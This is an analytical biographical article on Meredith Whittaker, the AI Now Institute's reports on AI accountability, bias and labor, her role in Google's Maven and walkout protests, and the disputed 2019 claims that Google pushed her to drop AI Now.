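# Meredith Whittaker, the AI Now Institute and Google, 2016 to 2019

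## Whittaker's job at Google and the founding of AI Now

Meredith Whittaker is an American researcher who studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She worked at Google from 2006 to 2019. In 2017, she founded the AI Now Institute at New York University (NYU) with Kate Crawford, an academic who also held a research post at Microsoft. AI Now published reports on how AI companies, including Google, avoid accountability for the harm their systems cause. In April 2019, Whittaker said that Google had told her to abandon that work if she wanted to stay. Google denied that it had retaliated against her and said she could continue the work in her own time. She resigned that July and is now president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Signal messaging app.

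### From customer support to a research group

Whittaker studied rhetoric and English literature at Berkeley and joined Google in 2006 in an entry-level job. Xataka On's *Meredith Whittaker Spent 13 Years at Google* traces her rise from customer service representative to founder of her own research team. In between, she led product and engineering teams, according to the AI Now Institute's short biography, *Meredith Whittaker*. She also co-founded M-Lab (Measurement Lab), a worldwide network of servers that measures internet performance and publishes the results as open data.

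The research team, Google Open Research, worked with academics and open-source programmers on measuring net neutrality, on privacy and security, and on the social consequences of AI. Silicon Republic also calls Whittaker a program manager in Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organizations. One person can be both, but "research lead" and "program manager" suggest different jobs, and which title described her work mattered a good deal in 2019.

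Whittaker's interest in AI grew out of her measurement work. In an April 2019 interview, published by Recode as *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?*, she recalled spending years trying to settle what a measurement meant without reaching a stable answer. Meanwhile, she watched people feed data she knew was faulty or incomplete into AI systems and then make claims about the world that she did not find credible. She met Crawford on a bus to a conference. Crawford had studied large data systems as an academic for more than a decade and had similar worries, and Whittaker remembered being relieved to meet someone who thought about the problems in the same terms. Crawford said their project began about four years before the interview, around 2015. She said they had looked for an institute focused on the social, political and ethical implications of AI and found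 none.

### From a White House symposium to NYU

AI Now began in July 2016 as a symposium that Crawford and Whittaker co-chaired with two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Economic Council, as Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues recount in *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017). NYU's Information Law Institute was also a partner. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts received briefing papers in advance, spent a day in a closed workshop, and then joined a free public program in the evening. The subjects were inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare. Both chairs worked for large AI companies at the time, so they were already combining those jobs with leading AI Now more than a year before the institute was founded.

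The second symposium took place at the MIT Media Lab in the summer of 2017, and by then the White House had changed hands. In their opening talk, printed in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), the founders told the audience that the government's work on AI policy had stalled and that the science office no longer took an active part in it. They then announced a research institute of their own in New York, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner. It would do empirical research in four areas:

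- bias and inclusion
- labor and automation
- rights and liberties
- safety and critical infrastructure

AI Now formally launched on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* introduced Crawford and Whittaker as the newest faculty members in the engineering school's Department of Technology, Culture and Society. Six NYU schools backed the institute: engineering, business, law, data science, education and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. The university billed it as the first institute of its kind and the first AI research institute founded and led by women. Its advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Another member, Nicole Wong, had been a senior lawyer at Google and later a deputy chief technology officer under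 Obama.

### Two employers, several funders

Whittaker was a Distinguished Research Scientist at NYU and the founder of the Google group, according to the ACLU's *Meredith Whittaker*. Crawford similarly worked at both a university and a technology company. HKW's *Kate Crawford*, a speaker's biography from a Berlin arts center, lists her as a Distinguished Research Professor at NYU and a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research New York.

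Whittaker and Crawford both disclosed their company ties. The author page of the 2017 report lists "Google Open Research" directly after Whittaker's name, ahead of NYU and AI Now. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists Google and Microsoft last among their affiliations. Its other eight authors gave only AI Now and NYU, so the only people with declared company ties were the two who ran the institute. Journalists noticed the affiliations and sometimes overstated them. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can’t Explain AI’s Decisions It Shouldn’t Use It* (2017) described AI Now as a group of researchers from NYU, Google Open Research and Microsoft Research, which a reader could easily have taken for a joint venture. When Recode's Kara Swisher asked about her Google job, Whittaker answered that she was there "in my AI Now capacity today, but I do have a dual affiliation."

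An affiliation line does not show how many hours Google expected Whittaker to work on its own projects, whether AI Now counted toward her Google job, or which manager could tell her to stop working on it.

AI Now's foundation grants are easier to trace than its other funding. The Ford Foundation approved $250,000 in October 2017 for NYU to create a civil rights post at AI Now, running from January 2018 to August 2020. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Now Institute*, lists $1.5 million in 2017 from Luminate, a funder set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The same line appears twice, so it may refer to one grant or two. The AI Now Institute (2017) credited the MacArthur Foundation with support in its press release on the 2017 report but gave no figure.

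Corporate money is murkier. Wired has reported that Google was one of AI Now's funders. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among the past ones. InfluenceWatch is a watchdog site with a political quarrel with groups like AI Now, but for this list it cites AI Now's own website, which makes the list more credible than the site's commentary. DeepMind is an AI laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Wired's "Google" could therefore be DeepMind under a looser name, or a separate gift. InfluenceWatch gives neither dates nor amounts. A company that once sponsored a workshop and a company that paid a third of the salaries would look the same on such a list, so it cannot settle how far AI Now relied on the firms it studied. (The AI Now Institute no longer accepts corporate donations.)

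Everyone who agreed to this arrangement had something to gain from it. Whittaker kept a Google job while building a career as a critic, and she seems to have recognized that the company had helped her do so. CNN Business' *One year after the Google walkout, key organizers reflect on the risk* (2019) quotes her farewell email, in which she acknowledged the chance she had had to become a "researcher and a public voice on AI issues." AI Now got a founder who had seen from the inside how companies produce their data, and NYU got a new institute that brought in grants and attention. Google could show policymakers that it employed someone whom the White House had trusted to chair a meeting on AI's social effects, though whether its managers thought of her in that way is a guess. There is at least a small sign of something similar at Microsoft, whose research arm includes the 2017 report by Campolo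 and colleagues among its own publications.

The arrangement caused Google little trouble as long as AI Now mainly criticized other institutions. The 2017 report's first recommendation, which was the one that made the news, concerned courts, schools, hospitals and welfare offices that rely on "black box" software, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. Google had more to lose once the subject became its own contracts and treatment of staff.

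Confidentiality was a problem from the start, because an employee learns things about unreleased projects that she may not publish. Her employer has reason to worry that some of this information will appear in a report, and readers can reasonably wonder what she knew and left out.

### Project Maven

In early 2018, discussion turned to Google's own contracts. The year before, Google had become a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which it built AI to identify objects in drone footage. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that most of the staff found out only when an employee wrote about it on an internal network. Executives told worried employees that the work was defensive, but some still feared that it would make drone strikes deadlier and lead to more military deals.

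Whittaker wrote the petition that asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project. More than 3,000 employees signed it, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. Someone leaked it to the New York Times in April 2018. The organizers made sure that a question about Maven came up at every weekly all-staff meeting, and kept count of colleagues who resigned over it. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons.

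Most of the activists saw this as a victory, but Pichai did not fully agree. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said later that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually worked on AI. Both accounts can be true, because some of the people who objected were senior engineers who had raised concerns before most of the company had heard of Maven. Whittaker also joined the opposition to Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google had been developing in secret and that The Intercept exposed in August 2018.

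### The Google Walkout

The next protest was about Google's handling of sexual misconduct, not AI. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package after an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company considered credible. Rubin disputed the report. The day after the report, Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, which Google owns, set up an internal mailing group for angry colleagues and shared it first with a list for new and expectant mothers. Over the weekend a core group of seven to nine organizers, including Whittaker, came together and collected hundreds of anonymous stories from staff through an online form.

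On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers in 50 cities left their desks, starting in Tokyo and moving west with the clock. The Google Walkout had five demands:

1. an end to forced arbitration, the contract clause that sends employees' complaints to a private process in place of a court
2. a commitment to end inequity in pay and opportunity
3. a public report on sexual harassment at the company
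4. a clear and inclusive process for reporting sexual misconduct
5. a chief diversity officer who answers directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board

Management was friendly to the protest at first. Pichai expressed support beforehand, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, walked out with the staff. Google then dropped forced arbitration for harassment and assault claims, and in February 2019 for all employee claims. The change did not cover contract workers or several of Alphabet's other companies. Google produced an internal report on harassment, but not a public one. A year after the protest, CNN Business reported that Google had still not met the demands about pay and about whom the diversity officer reported to.

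By the end of 2018, Whittaker's organizing and her research had become difficult to separate. AI Now published its 2018 report in December, a month after the walkout, with Whittaker as first author. The introduction attributes a wave of protest by technology workers to the news about Project Maven. The report's recommendations to technology companies include "a commitment to end pay and opportunity inequity," which is almost word for word the walkout's second demand. The report also recommends that companies protect people who lead protests against their decisions. Whittaker had led such protests at Google and still worked there, and the report carried a university's letterhead and listed Google beside her name.

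Whittaker resigned from Google in July 2019, after 13 years, though some biographical summaries wrongly end her time there in 2018. In May 2019 Kowitt was still describing her as the leader of Google Open Research. Whittaker took a severance payment and went to work for AI Now full time. She declined to give CNN Business details of the payment.

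## What AI Now's reports argued about accountability, labor and power

AI Now demanded more of technology companies over the years when Whittaker was both writing for it and working at Google. The strongest criticism in the early reports was of governments that used software they could not explain. By December 2018, she and her co-authors wanted companies to give up legal protections, put workers on their boards and let employees refuse projects.

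### Public agencies and their "black boxes"

The first AI Now report, in 2016, drew on the discussion at the White House symposium. As Whittaker and colleagues recalled two years later, it recommended that two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, not restrict research into AI accountability. The first prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and the second prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted material. Both can put researchers at legal risk when they test a company's system without its permission. Exempting this research would have taken little from companies except a way to threaten critics.

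In 2017, Campolo and colleagues called for core public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, whether the agencies had licensed the software from vendors or written it themselves. At a minimum, they wanted public auditing and testing. Their main concern was due process, a person's right to fair treatment when the government makes a decision about them.

The same list included recommendations that companies test systems for bias before release, monitor them afterward, publish data on women and minorities in AI research, and hire experts from outside computer science. A company could have done all of this and kept full control of its business. But two other passages anticipated the later reports. The report warned that software for hiring and managing staff could increase "owner power under the guise of technical neutrality," and the last of its ten recommendations was that codes of ethics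 need strong oversight.

### How an algorithmic impact assessment would work

In April 2018, the month the Maven petition leaked, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, turned the complaint about black boxes into a procedure. Crawford and Whittaker were the other two authors. They borrowed the idea from environmental law, which requires US federal agencies to study the effects of a project before going ahead. An algorithmic impact assessment would do the same for an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or guides decisions about people. It would go as follows:

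1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, even if it believes it has none. The definition should leave out a spell-checker but include a tool that assigns children to schools.
2. It lists the systems it uses or plans to use, with their purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable.
3. It assesses each system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with them. It writes a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else.
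4. It sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months, and keeps a public log of who they are.
5. The public comments on all of this before the agency makes a final decision to use the system.
6. Anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
7. The agency repeats the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

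Reisman and colleagues wanted the process to cover donated software too. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it easier for the city council to overlook. They also wanted government contracts to require vendors to waive trade secrecy over test results and evidence of unequal effects. They argued that many audits would not need a system's source code, because researchers could learn enough from its inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm.

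Whittaker and colleagues describe a case from Arkansas that illustrates what the process might have changed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, signed up for a state home-care program after moving there in 2008. A nurse visited her and decided she needed 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor used a new, proprietary algorithm, which gave Dobbs 32 hours. The state offered no explanation and no chance to respond. Hundreds of other disabled people also had their hours cut sharply. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and won a ruling that the new system was erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then many people had already lost care.

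Under the 2018 proposal, Arkansas would have had to announce the algorithm before adopting it and estimate its effect on people with different disabilities. Researchers could have asked to run old cases through it and compare the results with the nurses' decisions. Legal Aid could have objected, and sued if necessary, before anyone lost hours of care. But a state determined to spend less could have disclosed the cuts, heard the objections and gone ahead, unless a court or an oversight body stopped it.

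Reisman and colleagues expected some of the problems. Agencies might treat the assessment as a box to tick. Outside auditing might become unpaid work for researchers and the communities they consult, while in-house auditors "could become captured by the incentives of their clients." They suggested remedies including an independent, publicly funded oversight body. The worry about in-house auditors applies equally to researchers employed by AI companies, as two of the four authors were.

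The agency would also have a lot of control over its own assessment, since it would write the definition and the first list of possible harms. *Assembling Accountability*, a later review of impact assessments by the research institute Data & Society, argues that deciding what counts as an "impact" is part of deciding what an organization has to answer for. The AI Now proposal partly addresses this by letting the public contest the definition. Canada's government now requires its agencies to complete a checklist assessment, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. The checklist format makes the idea easy to adopt, but it also makes box-ticking more likely.

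### The accountability gap

Impact assessments applied only to public agencies, so they would not have covered most of Google's business. The December 2018 report was much broader. Whittaker and colleagues argued that an "accountability gap" was growing between the people who build and profit from AI and the people most likely to suffer when it goes wrong. They blamed weak regulation, the small number of companies able to build AI at scale, poor internal governance and the social distance between engineers and the people their systems affect. Secrecy and speed made the gap worse, they argued, and developers could launch a product quickly and leave its social consequences to the legal and policy departments.

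AI Now used self-driving cars as an example. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in the Phoenix area. Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking, yet the person minding the car got the blame. Arizona had let companies test on public roads without settling who would be liable for a crash. Even after the death, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, announced a program for Phoenix residents to ride in its cars as test subjects. Uber and Waymo stood to gain from the experiment, while pedestrians who had never agreed to it shared the risk.

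### Ethics principles without enforcement

Whittaker and her colleagues examined the AI principles that came out of the Maven protest at Google. They accepted that ethical codes can be useful because they give employees and the public something to measure a company against. But they objected that Google had neither told the public who would oversee the principles nor named an ethics board. Outsiders could compare a decision with the principles after Google had made it, but they could not see how managers had reached it and had no power to reverse it. Whittaker and her colleagues also worried that companies would use such codes to put off binding regulation.

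Their best evidence was Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China. Google had promised not to build technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human rights organizations said that Dragonfly violated those principles, while Google's chief executive defended it as "exploratory." Google had not canceled it when the report came out.

They also cited an experiment in which researchers told engineers to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, when making decisions. The instruction had no observed effect compared with a control group. Reading about real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, seemed more likely to make people reflect.

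This is weak evidence for a general claim about ethics codes. The experiment tested a reminder to individuals, not a company rule that managers enforce. The Dragonfly case partly supports having codes, since critics could not have accused Google of breaking a promise if it hadn't made one. Maven fits the claim better, because employees applied pressure before Google adopted its principles.

The report also objected to who writes the codes, citing a review of prominent statements on ethical AI that found most of them left moral judgment to a small group of experts. The statements covered how to build AI well but mostly skipped whether to build a given system at all.

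### Hidden labor

Whittaker and colleagues used the term "hidden labor" for the work people do, usually out of sight, to make AI systems function. Some label the examples a system learns from, and others check content it has flagged. The group cited a survey by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks of this kind. A substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage. Academic researchers also depended on these workers. The number of scientific articles mentioning "crowdsourcing" rose from under 1,000 in 2008 to over 20,000 in 2016.

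*Anatomy of an AI System*, a 2018 essay and map by Crawford and Vladan Joler, traced a single Amazon Echo speaker from lithium mines in Bolivia to electronic waste heaps in Ghana, Pakistan and China. The December report used it to argue that auditing an algorithm alone misses much of the harm, and that an auditor also needs to know where the data came from and under what conditions people produced it.

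As part of its argument about power, the report also said that employers can use the prospect of automation to discourage demands for higher pay, even when the machines do not replace anyone. A former McDonald's chief executive had blamed the company's ordering kiosks on the campaign for a $15 minimum wage, but McDonald's flagship restaurant in Chicago reopened with more employees after installing them. One restaurant is not enough evidence to determine how automation affects jobs, but the example shows why workers might doubt such warnings.

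In 2018, Google's contract workers outnumbered its direct employees for the first time. Official employee counts rarely include contract workers.

### What the authors wanted from employers

Several of the ten recommendations in the December report would have changed how a company like Google treated its own staff and its critics:

- AI companies that sell to government should waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit.
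- Ordinary employees should have seats on the board of directors.
- Companies should set up external ethics boards and let independent experts audit important systems and publish the results.
- Employees should have the right to know what they are working on and to refuse it without retaliation. Whistleblowers and people who organize their colleagues need protection too.

The proposed waiver of trade secrecy had some legal support. *Litigating Algorithms*, a separate AI Now report, had examined five court disputes over government algorithms. Most of the judges had ruled that constitutional or civil rights outweighed the risk to a vendor's intellectual property. In Houston, teachers sued over software that the school district used to decide promotions and dismissals, and no district employee could explain or reproduce its scores. But the waiver covered only public-sector systems, so Google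 could have kept its search rankings secret.

The proposal for a board seat repeated the fifth demand of the Google Walkout. Google announced an outside ethics panel in the spring of 2019 but soon dissolved it.

The report justified the protections for employees by arguing that, without strong regulation, engineers were in an unusually good position to demand change because many of them had considerable bargaining power. Whistleblowers had told journalists about secret projects, which gave outside researchers and campaigners information they could use. The report described this as a new coalition and a hopeful model.

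Engineers are no more accountable to the public than executives are, and they have leverage only as long as their employer needs them. The coalition with outside groups was supposed to help with accountability. A right to refuse work would help engineers keep their leverage, but companies would have to grant it voluntarily or lawmakers would have to impose it.

### Who builds AI

AI Now had planned a report on race and gender for December 2018 but published it the following April, days before Whittaker publicly accused Google of retaliation. West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) described the report, *Discriminating Systems*, as a year-long pilot study based on existing research in computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. Paul (2019) reported in the Guardian article *'Disastrous' lack of diversity in AI industry perpetuates bias, study finds* that it covered more than 150 studies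 and reports.

The main figures on women came from several outside sources:

| Group | Share of women |
| --- | --- |
| Authors at 21 leading AI conferences | 18% |
| AI professors | under 20% |
| AI research staff at Facebook | 15% |
| AI research staff at Google | 10% |

The December report's figure of 12% for conference authors came from only three machine learning conferences in 2017, so the difference does not show a rise.

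For race, West and colleagues had only company-wide figures. Black employees made up 2.5% of Google's full-time workforce and 4% at both Facebook and Microsoft, which West and colleagues called "even worse" than the picture for women. The numbers do not quite support that, because they compare women's share of AI researchers with Black employees' share of whole workforces. Women are also about half the US population and Black people about 13%, so 10% for women and 2.5% for Black employees are each roughly a fifth of the group's population share. Better data was lacking partly because technology firms had resisted releasing any diversity figures for years. Google, Facebook and Apple published their first ones only in 2014.

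The report's central claim was that discrimination in the workplace and bias in AI products are "two versions of the same problem." Its leading example was Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which learned from the company's past hiring and began to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" or named an all-women's college. Engineers tried to make the tool treat such terms neutrally, but they could not be sure they had removed the bias and eventually abandoned it.

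The Amazon case is good evidence that a company's hiring habits can end up in its software. But West and colleagues also argued that the people who build AI shape its biases, and the case is weaker evidence for that. A team with equal numbers of men and women would have had the same skewed records, though it might have spotted the problem sooner. West and colleagues saw another sign of a link between AI's builders and its biases in Amazon's attacks on research into its face recognition system, because the two researchers were women of color. But Amazon had a commercial reason to dispute the findings whoever had produced them.

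The report discussed Google as an employer. It cited a Labor Department audit that had found a gap of "six to seven standard deviations" between men's and women's pay in nearly every job category. That figure means the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the gap's size in pay. The recommendations included publishing pay by race and gender and the number of harassment claims, and extending fair pay to contract workers. Several of these echoed the demands of the Google Walkout. The title page still listed Whittaker as part of Google Open Research.

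### Objections to the reports

AI Now's annual reports relied heavily on cases in which AI systems had gone wrong. Such cases can prove that a kind of harm exists and show how it happens, but they cannot show how common it is or whether earlier human decisions were any better. Whittaker and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the debate over whether AI systems cause harm and bias "has been settled." That claim is fair if it means only that some systems do.

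AI Now's reports had a partial answer on human bias. They admitted that a caseworker may be unfair too, but argued that one flawed system can repeat its mistake across an entire population. Overall figures were lacking because neither companies nor agencies had to reveal which systems they used. Impact assessments would have supplied that information. Secrecy is still only a reason to demand more data, not a substitute for it.

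A literature review can also pass on mistakes, and the December report contains a clear one. It describes an ACLU test in which Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photos of people who had been arrested, and gives an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white members. About a fifth of the 535 members were not white, so a 40% error rate among them would have produced more than 40 false matches on its own. The 40% was probably the non-white share of the 28 errors. That would still be about twice their share of Congress, but a much smaller disparity than the report gives.

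The other serious objection is that AI Now mixed research with campaigning. It joined the ACLU and more than 30 other groups in calling on Amazon to stop selling face recognition to government agencies, then assessed the same product in its annual report. The institute did this openly, and the December report has a section called "Research and Organizing." The report also has more than 200 endnotes, so readers can check the sources for its claims. People who study a harm may also reasonably conclude that someone should stop it.

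The report's omission of Whittaker's own part in the events is harder to defend. The passages on Maven and the walkout credit "Google employees" and "organizers" and describe the Maven petition as a success, but do not mention that Whittaker, the report's first author, had a leading part in both. A reader who knew only that she worked at Google might have expected her to go easy on the company, but she was more likely to be biased against it.

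## The dispute over whether Google made her choose

When AI Now published *Discriminating Systems* in April 2019, Whittaker already had reason to think her job at Google was in danger. She later said a manager had warned her the previous December, less than two months after the walkout. She and Google agree that the company was going to stop paying her to work on AI Now, but they disagree about why and about whether she could have kept both roles.

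### Whittaker's account

Whittaker gave her most detailed account in a statement at a meeting of Google employees on 26 April 2019. According to Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site that drew on Wired's reporting, her manager told her in late December 2018 that she would probably have to leave Google Cloud, and in March that Cloud wanted more revenue and that AI Now and her work on AI ethics were "no longer a fit." The explanation seemed odd because Cloud had its own team working on ethical problems with AI. Whittaker also recalled the manager saying that there were "two kinds of people at Google," those who quit and those who stay, hate every minute of it and try to destroy it.

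She then found another place in the company. She said Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, approved her transfer to the Research and Machine Intelligence group on 1 April.

In the same few days she joined a protest against Google's new AI ethics council, which was supposed to help the company follow the principles it had adopted after Project Maven. The council had eight members and would have met four times a year, according to VentureBeat's *How Google treats Meredith Whittaker is important to potential AI whistleblowers*. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that it had no way to find out what AI work Google was doing. It was much weaker than the ethics boards AI Now had recommended in December, but the employees were protesting about one of its members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. Her critics objected to her statements about transgender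 people and immigrants. According to AI Now Institute's *Google retaliating against harassment protest organisers*, nearly 2,600 employees signed a petition against her appointment, including Whittaker, who also called the appointment "appalling" on Twitter. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

Whittaker said that Google canceled her transfer two weeks after the petition. Packt Hub reported that Dean had approved the transfer "a few days" before employees drafted the petition. That is hard to reconcile with the council's timeline, because it was dissolved three days after his approval. The approval and the petition must have been very close together, and Dean may not have known about the protest when he agreed to take her.

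On 22 April, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, the YouTube marketing manager who had started the walkout's mailing group, posted the April letter to internal mailing lists. Boing Boing published the text in an article whose author disclosed that he was a friend of Whittaker's. Whittaker wrote that her role would change "dramatically" and that Google would keep her only if she agreed to "abandon" AI Now and her research on AI ethics. She said she had learned this just after Google announced the end of the council. Her part of the letter was one paragraph and did not mention the warnings in December and March. Ten other employees signed the letter, according to *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019).

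The letter invited colleagues to the "Retaliation Town Hall" on 26 April. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Google Employees Call for ‘May 1 Day of Action’* that more than 350 people attended, and that an internal post put the total audience at roughly 10,000, including people who watched the video. In her town hall statement, Whittaker said that she had received "exceeds expectations" ratings for the past three years, all related to her work at AI Now, and that Google had supported that work until she began to organize. The Western Journal, a conservative site, quotes the statement from the Daily Caller, another conservative outlet, in *Google Accused of Retaliating Against Employees Who Criticize Company*.

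Google has not released the reviews, but if she was right about the ratings, her managers counted AI Now as part of her job and thought she did it well.

### Google's account

In its first public reply, which covered both women, Google said that it prohibits retaliation and investigates all allegations, that it regularly reorganizes teams and reassigns people as business needs change, and that "there has been no retaliation here."

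An unnamed person at the company gave a more specific explanation in The Hill's *Organizers of Google walkout say they've been targeted for retribution*. According to this person, Google had asked Whittaker to apply some of AI Now's research to the company's work on AI and ethics, but the partnership had "not come to fruition," and Google now wanted her to focus on her open-source work. The source said the new role was "not a demotion" and that she could "absolutely" continue at AI Now in her personal time. When she left in July, Google added that AI Now had taken up most of her time since 2016.

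This is a plausible business reason. Cloud was competing with Amazon and Microsoft, and it changed chief executives that winter, which often leads to reorganizations. A new management team could reasonably ask why a sales-driven division was paying someone to help run a university institute. Good performance ratings don't rule this out, because a company can think highly of a researcher and still decide it has no use for the research.

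But Google's explanation does not account for the canceled transfer. If AI Now did not suit Cloud, a move to the research division would have been an obvious solution, and the head of AI had apparently agreed to it. Google did not answer specific questions about the town hall, where Whittaker described the cancellation. Perhaps the move needed someone else's approval, or the research division would also have expected her to give up AI Now. Either would help Google's case, but the company has not publicly claimed either.

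Google later told CNN Business that its employee relations team had thoroughly investigated both women's claims and found no evidence of retaliation. Google was judging its own conduct, and the town hall's organizers had demanded an open investigation of the human resources department for mishandling complaints like these. Without access to the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the inquiry examined the transfer or who canceled it.

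### What "abandon" meant

Google's offer of "personal time" and Whittaker's word "abandon" can be reconciled. AI Now had been part of her paid work. If Google stopped allowing that, she would have to give up AI Now as a job, even if she could still write its reports at weekends. She had helped to found the institute and spent most of her time on it, so she could fairly call that abandoning it.

Others read the letter more strictly. Boing Boing wrote that Google had ordered her to end her association with AI Now, and the ACLU wrote that executives would force her to choose between the institute and her job. Those descriptions are overstated if the offer reported in The Hill was genuine. But an anonymous source described that offer on the day the letter became public, and it is unclear whether any manager had made it to Whittaker. She later gave a milder account than the letter's, telling CNN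 Business that she could have stayed in a different role or left.

Even if Google had offered her personal time, it could still have objected to particular reports as conflicts of interest or limited what she said about the company. Neither side has published a written agreement showing how much freedom she had.

### Why the December warning matters

The town hall statement, which gives a fuller account than the April letter, suggests that Whittaker more likely lost her role because of the walkout than because of the protest against the ethics council. The first warning came in December 2018, before the council existed, so it cannot have been a punishment for that protest. Read alone, the April letter suggests that the council protest was the cause.

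The earlier date also helps Google, since it suggests that Cloud was planning to move her before she embarrassed the company over James. But it does not rule out retaliation for the walkout, which took place about eight weeks before the warning. To rule that out, Google would need evidence that it was already planning the change in October. An email or a budget from that month would be stronger evidence than any of Google's later statements.

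Whittaker said that her treatment changed when she began to organize, but the timing weakens her explanation too. She had written the Maven petition in early 2018, and her three years of high ratings seem to have run through that year. If so, Google tolerated her organizing for most of a year, and organizing alone did not change her treatment. The walkout was a much larger protest and may have changed her managers' minds.

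Google may also have objected to the research. AI Now's 2018 report, which criticized Google's AI principles, came out in December, the same month as the warning. There is no direct evidence that it influenced the manager, and Whittaker blamed her organizing. But managers who disliked the report would have had as much reason to call AI Now a poor fit as those who disliked the walkout.

The canceled transfer is the best evidence that the council protest made things worse for Whittaker. Dean had approved the transfer five months after the walkout, when her part in it was well known, so the walkout alone doesn't easily explain why Google reversed the decision. The most reasonable reading of the dates is that Cloud had wanted her out since December, for reasons that may have been commercial, and that the April protest may have led Google to cancel the transfer.

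### Claire Stapleton's case

Stapleton had worked at Google for almost 12 years. She wrote in the April letter that two months after the walkout she learned that she would be demoted and would lose half the people who reported to her, as well as a project that the company had approved. She said that after she complained, her manager ignored her and she was told to go on medical leave, although she was not ill. Google investigated only after her lawyer contacted it, and then reversed the demotion, "at least on paper."

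The company's source told The Hill that YouTube was reorganizing its marketing team and that the change would affect others too. Executives also emailed thousands of employees to say that Stapleton had never been demoted. VentureBeat's *Google Walkout organizer walks away* (2019) reported that Stapleton, who was pregnant, resigned that June.

Stapleton's case makes Whittaker's more credible, because Stapleton had no outside institute that Google could call a poor fit. The two organizers worked in separate parts of the company and heard within weeks of each other that their jobs would change. At least four of the small core group of organizers left Google within a year of the walkout. Still, Google reorganized often, and there is no public evidence that the two women's managers were in contact.

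### The legal test for retaliation

The National Labor Relations Act, a US law of 1935, prohibits employers from punishing workers for protected concerted activity, which is joint action over their working conditions. They do not need to belong to a union. In cases that turn on the employer's motive, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the act, uses a test from its 1980 decision in a case called *Wright Line*:

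1. The employee took part in protected concerted activity.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. Hostility toward that activity was a reason for the employer's action.
4. If the evidence establishes all of this, the employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The walkout was almost certainly protected, since its demands concerned harassment, pay and arbitration. A 2014 National Labor Relations Board ruling also protected the organizers' use of Google's internal mailing lists, as OnLabor's *Google to NLRB* explains. Google was asking the board to overturn that ruling.

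Protests about what a company builds or whom it consults are less clearly protected by labor law. Sharon Block, a labor law expert at Harvard, told CNN Business that the law is "pretty narrow" and that there is some understanding that it protects organizing with an "immediate nexus" to working conditions. Engineers who object to building drone software can argue that they are protesting their own daily work, but Whittaker, as far as is known, did not work on Maven. The petition against James could have qualified for protection if it was partly about how Google treated its transgender employees, but a labor board could also have seen it as a dispute over company policy.

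Labor law probably did not protect AI Now's research, because most of it concerned the public and Whittaker wrote it with academics, not with other Google employees. Taking AI Now away from her could still have been illegal if Google did it to punish her for the walkout, because an employer may not punish an organizer by canceling her project. If Google did it because it disliked the reports, she probably had no remedy under labor law.

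She could easily have shown that Google knew about her organizing, because she had spoken about it publicly. Proving motive would have been harder. As evidence, she had the timing, the canceled transfer and the manager's remark about people who try to destroy the company. The remark sounds hostile to internal critics, but only Whittaker has described it publicly, and the manager might have remembered it differently.

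Google would then have argued that Cloud was going to drop AI Now anyway. Its best evidence would have been records from before the walkout and proof that Cloud had cut other work that earned no money. Google would also have needed an innocent reason for canceling the transfer.

All of this assumes that the act covered Whittaker, which it might not have, because it excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. She led Google Open Research, and SiliconANGLE (2019) calls a software engineer, Chris Lu, "one of her employees." Other sources describe her as a program manager, a title that often involves coordinating projects without authority over the people on them. Her title would not have decided whether she was a supervisor, because the board looks at a person's actual powers.

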